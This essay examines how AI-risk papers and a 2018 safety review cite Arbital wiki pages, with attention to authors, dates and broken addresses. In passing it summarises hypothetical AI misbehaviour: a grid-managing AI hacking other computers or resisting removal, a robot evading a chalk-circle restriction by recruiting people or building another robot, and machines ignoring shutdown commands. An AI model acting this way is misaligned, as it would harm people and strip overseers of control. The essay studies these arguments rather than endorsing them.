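If researchers cite the earliest convenient source, we would expect them to cite Omohundro or Bostrom for instrumental convergence and orthogonality, and Arbital for pivotal acts. Four works on AI risk from 2021 to 2024 support this for instrumental convergence, but they don't test it for orthogonality or pivotal acts. Their reference lists include eleven Arbital entries, none with a title about any of the three ideas.

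### Instrumental convergence

The argument for instrumental convergence doesn't assume that an AI wants power for its own sake. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal gives each of the four outcomes a random score between 0 and 1, being off is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the other three averages 0.75. Three quarters of these goals favour staying on. Alexander Turner and others proved a much more general result in 2021. According to Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Turner's team defined a state's "power" as its average value across many possible reward functions, and showed that optimal agents tend to move towards states with more of it.

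Carlsmith (2021) built *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report for the funder Open Philanthropy, around this idea. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. One of his examples is an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but during certain storms it supplies only town A. This failure is harmful but limited. The AI would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to work out how to supply town A better, or resisted people who tried to take it off the grid.

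Carlsmith considers the objection that most people don't spend their lives seeking power. He answers that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because it rarely pays off, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This shows that people's restraint depends partly on how hard power is to get. It is a weaker reply to the possibility that developers could train an AI never to consider such plans, which he accepts might turn out to be easy. He also says that this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

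He credits the list of intermediate goals to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, "following Omohundro (2008)". Ngo and colleagues cite Bostrom's 2012 article and add in an endnote that Omohundro made the original observation. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) cites Omohundro for describing the idea, *Superintelligence* for discussing it, and a 2016 workshop paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares for formalizing it. All three works rightly credit sources older than Arbital.

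One possible exception is a footnote on the link between misaligned behaviour and power-seeking, where Carlsmith cites Bostrom, Stuart Russell and "Yudkowsky (undated)". His reference list has several undated Arbital pages by Yudkowsky, but none has instrumental convergence in its title, so the printed text doesn't show which page he meant. Even if he meant an Arbital page, he cited it alongside an older source.

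### The eleven references to Arbital

| Work | Arbital page | Author given | Year given | Alias in the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Corporations vs. superintelligences | Unknown | None | `corps_vs_si` |
| Carlsmith | Optimization daemons | Unknown | None | `daemons` |
| Carlsmith | Superintelligent | Unknown | None | `superintelligent` |
| Carlsmith | Consequentialist cognition | Unknown (possibly Yudkowsky) | None | `consequentialist` |
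| Carlsmith | General intelligence | Unknown (possibly Yudkowsky) | None | `general_intelligence` |
| Carlsmith | AI safety mindset | Yudkowsky | None | `AI_safety_mindset` |
| Carlsmith | Big-picture strategic awareness | Yudkowsky | None | `big_picture_awareness` |
| Carlsmith | Omnipotence test for AI safety | Yudkowsky | None | `omni_test` |
| Carlsmith | Strong cognitive uncontainability | Yudkowsky | None | `strong_uncontainability` |
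| Ngo and colleagues | Nearest unblocked strategy | Yudkowsky | 2015 | `nearest_unblocked` |
| Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI* | Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent | Yudkowsky | 2015 | `optimized_agent_appears_coherent` |

None of the entries names Arbital except in the address, and every address uses an alias rather than the permanent id.

The single Arbital citation in Ngo and colleagues' paper is the most informative, because the paper also covers several ideas discussed earlier. A revision from 2024 or later cites Manheim and Garrabrant for Goodhart's law, Hubinger and colleagues for inner alignment, and Bostrom for instrumental convergence. It cites Arbital only for the nearest unblocked strategy, which had no direct counterpart in *Concrete Problems*. This suggests that Ngo and colleagues were willing to cite the wiki but had a paper to cite for almost everything else.

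They use the idea to explain why an AI that has learned some good goals could still be dangerous. In their example, an AI has learned to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, and it can think of many ways to make money, some of the most profitable ones will probably be honest by its standard but not by ours.

The Arbital page supports this use, although its restraints are penalties added by programmers, while Ngo and colleagues apply the idea to a restraint that the AI learned in training. They cite a 2020 paper by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, not the Arbital page, for their claim that the outcomes may be arbitrarily bad. The year 2015 is plausible, since Yudkowsky was referring to the page by March 2016.

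Ngo and colleagues could arguably have cited Arbital a second time. In an endnote, they give the argument behind Yudkowsky's example of the cauldron and the crowd of helpers, which was on Arbital by March 2016. They cite one of his talks instead, with a MIRI web address that contains the date 28 December 2016. The talk is a fair source and Yudkowsky still gets the credit, but a reader would date the argument by the talk. They also give the wrong title for the talk, though their title for the Arbital page is correct.

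### Carlsmith's unknown authors

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties, and he cites Arbital in a footnote to his definition of each. The first is "advanced capability", which means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. He mentions Arbital's page on general intelligence as one account of "AGI", a stronger concept that he doesn't need. The second is "agentic planning", which means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, based on a model of the world. He recommends Arbital's page on consequentialist cognition for more on this. The third is "strategic awareness", which means that this model is good enough to show the effects of gaining or losing power. He calls "big-picture strategic awareness", Yudkowsky's term on Arbital, a closely related concept.

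These footnotes only direct readers to a related discussion, so the pages don't have to support much. In two others he quotes Yudkowsky's text, which makes its relevance easier to judge. One is about how an AI could develop planning that its designers never intended. In the quoted passage, Yudkowsky suggests that optimizing anything hard enough may tend to produce planners, and gives humans as the example. That supports the footnoted claim, which is also only about what might happen. Yudkowsky's argument here is nearly the same as the one on Arbital's page about daemons.

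The other quotation is the "omnipotence test", which asks whether an AI would remain safe if it suddenly knew all facts and could bring about any outcome it chose. Carlsmith quotes it accurately for his purpose, as an example of a standard he doesn't use. He is interested in how a system behaves with the abilities it actually has. He also doubts there is a single answer to what an omnipotent version of the Coca-Cola Company, or of his mother's dog, would do.

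He relies on these pages but had trouble establishing who wrote them. He cites "Arbital here (no author listed, but I believe it is Yudkowsky)" in one footnote and "Arbital (undated, and no author listed, but I believe it's Yudkowsky)" in another. These are the only two cases in the four works where the site's name is given in place of an author's. Elsewhere he attributes what seems to be the same page on consequentialism to Yudkowsky without expressing doubt, while the reference list has "Unknown (possibly Yudkowsky)".

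This is evidence that the live site didn't always make the author easy to find, even though it stored the names. But the list credits "Optimization daemons" to "Unknown" and also includes *Risks from Learned Optimization*, whose bibliography attributes that page to Yudkowsky, so a little more checking would have helped.

The missing years may have little to do with Arbital, since the list also omits the year for several forum posts, such as Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", which Carlsmith dates to 2019 in a footnote. The list also includes *Risks from Learned Optimization* twice, under 2019 and under 2021, the year of a later revision. Every Arbital entry has an access date, 29 April 2022, which neither of the other two works gives.

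### Three works by Yudkowsky in "Absolutist AI"

Barrington proposes training AI systems to treat some acts as forbidden however much good they would do. The usual objection comes from "coherence arguments". An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each trade and end up where it started, with less money. According to these arguments, a sufficiently advanced agent would get rid of such inconsistencies and come to maximize expected value, which would leave it with no absolute prohibitions.

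Barrington's agent first compares acts by how seriously it expects them to violate a duty, and rounds the result. It considers their expected value only if there is a tie. The paper's example is a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, pointed at a woman named Amber. Pulling the trigger kills her but saves many other people if the loaded chamber is in position, and otherwise only frightens her.

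An agent would refuse to pull the trigger if it knew the chamber was loaded, because that would be killing, and also if it knew the chamber was empty, because that would frighten Amber for nothing. But suppose the agent doesn't know, counts a killing as −1, and rounds expected violations to the nearest 0.1. The expected violation is −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the agent pulls the trigger if enough lives are at stake. Pulling the trigger under uncertainty when it would refuse in either known case violates the sure thing principle, a standard axiom of decision theory, so the agent can't be maximizing expected value.

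Barrington replies that the agent would have no reason to change. Its training would penalize forbidden risks even when they turned out well, so dropping its duties would lower its reward. Barrington acknowledges that this reply depends on developers specifying those duties precisely.

The three works by Yudkowsky are sources for the coherence arguments. "Yudkowsky 2015" is the Arbital page *Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent*. "Yudkowsky 2016" is the talk on MIRI's website that Ngo and colleagues also cite. "Yudkowsky 2019" is a LessWrong post, *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities*. The Arbital entry has the right kinds of details, including an author, a year and a title.

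It is less clear whether the page supports the claim. Barrington cites it with nine other works for the statement that many people believe advanced agents "will adopt a value function and proceed to maximize expected value". The claim in the Arbital title, that such agents will *appear* coherent, is weaker. Another of the ten works is Rohin Shah's *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior*, which, judging by its title, is an odd source for that belief. The ten citations are more useful as a reading list for the debate than as evidence of who holds the view.

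Barrington also cited Arbital despite having an older source, since the string of citations begins with two works by Omohundro from 2008. The rule that researchers use Arbital only when they have nothing older therefore doesn't always hold. The same reference list contains a worse error in its entry for the corrigibility paper, where Benja Fallenstein appears only as "Benja", even though that paper was formally published.

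### A paper with no Arbital references

Kovarik and colleagues cite 29 works, none of them an Arbital page. They ask what a formal model would have to include to test the claim that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction, and they take no position on whether the claim is true. For example, a model can't test an argument that depends on an AI taking things apart for resources if nothing in the model can be taken apart.

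One step in the argument they examine is that restrictions on a sufficiently powerful AI will fail because there are so many ways around them. They imagine people drawing a chalk circle around a robot and telling it to stay inside. The robot might persuade someone outside to act for it, build a second robot from its own parts, fall over in a way that damages its memory of the order, or find a method its designers had never thought of.

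This closely resembles Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy, especially the version in which the AI builds another machine or pays people to do what its programmers have forbidden. Kovarik and colleagues cite no source for this step, but they say they don't claim the argument is new. They probably knew of Arbital, since van Merwijk also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which cites the page on daemons. They probably didn't omit it for being informal either, since their reference list includes several forum posts. The resemblance is close enough that a reference to Arbital would have been desirable, but the lack of one doesn't show that the wiki lost credit, because the general point that a clever agent can get around rules is old and obvious.

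### Orthogonality and pivotal acts remain untested

No title in the four reference lists mentions orthogonality. Ngo and colleagues make a related argument without using the name: a highly capable AI might understand what its developers wanted and still not adopt it as a goal, because training selects for good scores and for properties such as simplicity, which need not coincide with good intentions. They cite Bostrom's 2012 article elsewhere, but not for this point. Their argument is about how training works, so it doesn't clearly call for a reference to a thesis about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

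No title in the lists mentions pivotal acts either, but this doesn't count against Arbital, because a paper that has no use for the term doesn't need a source for it. Carlsmith, for instance, says he is less focused than some writers on scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world, which are the scenarios where a pivotal act matters most. The four works therefore can't show whether the Arbital page is the main written source for the term. Only papers that discuss pivotal acts directly could settle that, and it is still a guess that they cite Arbital.

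## Whether the wiki form cost the authors credit

Arbital's writers could have received less credit because they published on a wiki. Readers may not have been able to tell who wrote a page, and a page that people can keep editing has no fixed date or version. Citation databases may leave such pages out, and their web addresses may stop working. Any loss of credit may instead have other causes. Perhaps few people read the pages, and we have already seen that many of the ideas had older sources and that some later papers added enough to deserve the citation themselves.

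Comparing Arbital with blog posts helps to separate these explanations, because neither is peer reviewed. If researchers avoided Arbital because it was informal, they would probably have avoided blogs too. If they cited blogs carefully but Arbital carelessly, the cause is more likely to be something about wikis.

### A review that cites both

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveys research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of tasks. The reference list in the version of 22 May 2018 includes thirteen pieces that seven individual writers had posted on blogs, forums or personal websites. Three are by Paul Christiano, two by the essayist Gwern and one by Alex Irpan. All thirteen entries give the writer's name, a year, a title, a web address and the date the reviewers visited the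 page. So Everitt and colleagues did not object to informal sources, and they took some care in citing them.

The list also has one Arbital entry, which reads "Arbital (2018). Reflective stability", followed by an address and a visit on 6 May 2018.

Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can build a successor or change its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. Suppose an agent accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 90. It would accept a plan to build a copy of itself, with an expected score of 92, but also a plan to build a maximizer, with an expected score of 99. Its willingness to settle for a good enough plan therefore isn't stable. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in that respect, because it will only build others that care only about paperclips.

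Everitt and colleagues cite the page for the claim that some agents may be reflectively unstable, "preferring to change the principles by which they select actions". The page supports this, although its definition is a little wider and includes the agent in its example, which doesn't rule out such a change but has no preference for it.

### Names and dates

The reviewers found a relevant page and used it correctly, but credited it to the website. In the same list, they name Yudkowsky as the author of four other online pieces, including two LessWrong posts. Yet a mirror shows a full byline on a closely related page, *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016), with his name and 9 March 2016 as the date of both creation and last update. That page discusses properties that a self-modifying AI would choose to keep, whichever of them it started with.

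The year in the reviewers' entry is probably wrong too. The project had stopped in 2017, so "2018" looks like the year they visited the page. Anyone using that entry to establish who was first would probably date the page too late.

Two other entries in the list also have an organization as author and 2018 as the year. Both are for pages by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop. The reviewers visited both pages on 12 January 2018, so either AI Impacts published both in the first twelve days of that year or 2018 is again the year of the visit. Riedel and Deibel write in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a 2020 post about their catalogue of safety research, that AI Impacts publishes much of its research on a wiki that anyone can read but only insiders can edit.

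In this list, all thirteen pieces from blogs, forums and personal sites have a named writer, but none of the three pages from Arbital and AI Impacts does. The numbers are small, and AI Impacts may have wanted readers to cite it as an organization. Still, this is the best evidence that the wiki form itself kept an author from getting credit, because the same reviewers cited both kinds of page at about the same time.

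Other researchers were better at crediting authors. The reference lists discussed so far contain twenty Arbital entries: eleven in the works on AI risk, six in the survey of embedded agency, and one each in Worley's paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization* and the 2018 review. Of the twenty, fourteen name a person without qualification, and ten have no year.

Most of the problems come from one report, Carlsmith's, whose list accounts for all five entries with an unknown or uncertain author and nine of the ten without a year. Of the other eleven entries, ten name a person and ten give a year, although the review's year is probably wrong. These works are not a random sample, so we can't use the proportions to estimate how often researchers in general make mistakes when citing Arbital. They do show that the wiki made mistakes easier to make, but still avoidable.

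The mistakes happen partly because a paper takes less work to cite than a wiki page. When a commenter suggested a machine-readable citation system, one of the catalogue's compilers replied that their software could produce a complete reference from a paper's identifying number in one click, or from its title in two or three. A wiki page has no such number, so the person citing it may have to decide what counts as the author and the date.

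Automatic tools and formal papers don't guarantee accurate citations either. The review gives the same preprint number for Toby Walsh's article "The Singularity May Never Be Near" and Roman Yampolskiy's reply, "The Singularity May Be Near". The number dates from February 2016, which matches Walsh's article, so a reader who uses it to look up the reply will probably get Walsh's article instead.

### Addresses that stop working

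The address in the review's Arbital entry would probably have failed even while Arbital was running normally. Where the alias should have only an underscore, the printed address also has codes for a curly bracket and a backslash before it and a code for another bracket after it. Typesetting software commonly needs a backslash before an underscore, so one program probably added these characters and another encoded them in the address.

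At least nine other addresses in the list contain the same kind of stray codes, including those of a European Commission page, a White House report, one of Gwern's essays and both of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts, so this damage has nothing to do with wikis. However, the LessWrong addresses also contain a short code for each post, such as "wf", which might be enough to identify it, while the Arbital address identifies its page only by the alias. A permanent id would have been undamaged because it contains only letters and digits.

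Arbital's slow decline was a more serious threat to old references, since by the end even a correct address might not load. Pages on blogs and personal sites can also stop loading. The review cites a 2006 web page by Theodore Modis that was originally on CompuServe, an early internet service, but links to a copy in the Internet Archive. The copy's address includes the date it was saved, 20 May 2006.

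A link to an archived copy of an Arbital page would not have depended on Arbital's servers, and it would have shown readers the version that the researcher had read. Everitt and colleagues evidently knew about archived links, but they had no particular reason to use one for a page that loaded when they visited it.

### What the databases count

Two large collections of alignment research exist, but neither yields a count of citations to Arbital, which would help measure how much credit it received.

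Riedel and Deibel's catalogue covers research on the safety of "transformative" AI, the TAI in its title. They aimed for nearly complete coverage only of books, papers and reports that safety organizations produced between 2016 and 2020, which account for about 360 items. The catalogue also lists about 570 others, including older work and blog posts, which they collected less systematically. They put wikis in a catch-all category, "web content", along with blog posts, public forum posts and press releases. They accepted web content only if they judged it well known in the field, and described their coverage of it as haphazard.

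They then excluded web content, anything from 2015 or earlier, and anything without a link to a safety organization. This rules out Yudkowsky's *AI alignment* page because it is on a wiki. The page is also too old if it is dated to March 2015, when he created it, but not if it is dated to January 2017, when he last changed it. The lack of a fixed date can therefore affect whether a page is counted, as well as how people cite it.

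The catalogue was meant partly to help donors assess organizations by their research. It divides credit for each paper and its citations equally among the organizations involved. Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, but nothing he wrote on Arbital adds to MIRI's totals. Riedel and Deibel warned readers to be particularly careful when using their data to judge MIRI, because MIRI works in an unusual way. They also called the general drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive".

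Blog and forum posts are at the same disadvantage. The catalogue contained 358 web items when it appeared, including 161 from three forums: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum. One of the compilers noted that such posts don't collect citations on Google Scholar, which supplied most of the catalogue's citation counts. Christiano's forum posts therefore have no advantage over Yudkowsky's wiki pages. If Arbital's writers lost credit through poor coverage, they lost it because they published informally, and publishing on a blog instead would not have helped.

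There may also be a feedback effect. Riedel and Deibel found many of the papers in their catalogue by going through existing reviews, including the one by Everitt and colleagues. An Arbital page that the reviews don't mention is less likely to enter the catalogue, so researchers who use the catalogue are less likely to find it. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

The other collection includes far more of Arbital. For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) gathered alignment writing from many media, because the field shares ideas quickly and in scattered places, which makes it hard for newcomers to follow. Of the 582 wiki entries in their dataset, 223 (about 38%) come from Arbital. But they analyzed only preprints and Alignment Forum posts, and followed citations only to preprints, so their results don't show whether a paper cited Arbital.

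Kirchner and colleagues clearly knew about Arbital and considered it part of the literature. They collected 223 of its pages, but that figure doesn't measure how often anyone cited those pages.

### Older sources and fuller papers

The 2018 review is also a good test of the rival explanations, because it covers many of the same ideas as Arbital. Everitt and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's 2009 LessWrong post "Value is Fragile" for the danger of optimizing a goal that leaves out some human values, and a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein for penalizing an AI's impact on the world.

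| Idea | Main source in the review | Older than Arbital? |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | Bostrom | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro; Bostrom | Yes |
| Corrigibility | Soares and colleagues | Yes |
| Side effects of an incomplete goal | Yudkowsky's "Value is Fragile" | Yes |
| Limiting impact | Armstrong and Levinstein | No |
| Goodhart's law | Goodhart; Manheim and Garrabrant | Goodhart only |

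The reviewers did not need Arbital for the first four ideas. For side effects, the older source is an informal post by Yudkowsky himself, so he kept the credit and the wiki lost no credit it was due.

Armstrong and Levinstein's paper is newer than Arbital's page on low impact, which existed by March 2016. But that page credits Armstrong with most of the early suggestions, so citing him is fair. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper is probably newer than Arbital's "Goodhart's Curse" page. The reviewers cite the paper for its categories of Goodhart's law, which the Arbital page doesn't contain.

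The clearest omission is in Everitt and colleagues' discussion of machines that accept being switched off because they are uncertain about what people want. They write that such a machine may ignore a shutdown command when the human is likely to choose badly, and they cite papers that disagree about whether this is desirable. They don't cite Arbital's argument about fully updated deference, which is stronger because it applies even if the human never makes a mistake. The page was probably available by then, and citing it would have added a point missing from the review. But one omission from a survey of an entire field is weak evidence of a bias against wikis, especially when the reviewers cited another page on the same site.

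### Did anyone read the pages?

LessWrong's explanation for the neglect, that the platform never took off, has some support from someone who should have known the pages well. When the forum promoted its selection of Arbital articles in 2025, the person who wrote the recommendation admitted that the concept of "epistemic and instrumental efficiency" was new to them, even though it is among the forum's top recommendations. Yudkowsky uses the concept to make "smarter than you" more specific. An efficient agent, in his sense, never makes a mistake that you could have predicted.

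The forum's team also thought that a wiki page would not attract enough readers by itself. The selection was a wiki page, and the team published a copy as an ordinary post "to ensure visibility". People see a post and start discussing it on a particular date, while a wiki page may grow over months without many people ever reading it at the same time. This would be a disadvantage of the format, but it affects how many people find a page rather than how they treat it afterwards.

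The pages' small readership can't explain every missing citation. Garrabrant and Christiano knew some of the pages because they had contributed to them. Everitt and colleagues, who worked at the Australian National University, far from MIRI's office, found a page so minor that it isn't among the 38 entries in LessWrong's selection. The mirror's copy of "Reflective stability" contains an unfinished note reminding the writer to "untangle possible confusion" about whether stability is a good thing. Researchers could reasonably hesitate to cite such a draft, whether it was on a wiki or a blog.

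An idea can also become so familiar that people use it without citing its source, and eventually many of them don't know that it had one. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." The unattributed evolution example in *Deep Learning for Physicists* looks like a case of this.

Merton's idea would explain Arbital's few citations only if researchers had cited the pages at first and then stopped as the ideas became common knowledge. There is little sign of those early citations. The 2018 review appeared only about a year after the project ended, yet it cites just one page. It also cites sources for ideas that everyone in the field knew, including Goodhart's 1975 paper and, on whether reason can produce goals, David Hume's *Treatise* of 1738. Review writers are more careful than most about citing sources, though, so obliteration might be easier to find in ordinary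 papers.

Changes of name probably matter more. According to LessWrong's list, Arbital's "context disaster" would now be called "misgeneralization". The page is about whether a system that behaves well in training will still do so when it is much smarter and in use. Researchers who search for the newer term won't find the old title, and "daemon" has the same problem. A wiki has an advantage here because somebody can add the new name to an old page, while a published paper's title usually can't be changed.

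### References after the 2025 import

The pages work on LessWrong, but moving them there complicated references to them. LessWrong planned to redirect links from the old site to the matching new pages once Yudkowsky had approved, and hoped this would take only a few weeks. The redirects would fix references with correct addresses, including those that use an alias, if LessWrong's software still recognizes the alias. They would not fix the damaged address in the 2018 review unless someone had planned for such errors.

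The same page can now have several addresses. LessWrong's *reflective stability* has the same definition and examples as the mirror's copy, and the Alignment Forum hosts a third copy. None of these is at the address that Everitt and colleagues printed. A program that counts citations by matching addresses would treat the four addresses as different works, so even accurate references could be split among several records.

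The copies also show authorship differently. Researchers who copy LessWrong's "Edited by" line instead of a mirror's byline may credit whoever tidied up the page, and the line doesn't show when the page was created.

Mirrors can leave out parts of the original site. On Arbital, a page could have several "lenses", or tabs with different treatments of the same subject. According to a comment under LessWrong's announcement, the mirror lacks the menu for choosing between them, as well as many smaller features. The commenter still found it a very good resource to link to.

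People can now edit the pages again. LessWrong invites changes, particularly to unfinished pages, but sets a higher standard for edits to good pages written in a "single author" voice. "Reflective stability", which still has its reminder in the text, seems like a natural candidate for improvement. An improved version might no longer be the text that the 2018 review cited. Readers can check the edit history, which now also includes changes to summaries and to details such as a page's title.

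Lenses create another difficulty because the forum orders them by how many people like them. According to one comment, a new lens can replace the original if it becomes popular enough. A reader who follows a reference to Yudkowsky could then reach the right address but see someone else's article first. LessWrong allows links to individual lenses, so researchers can avoid this by linking to the one they used and including its author and the date they read it.
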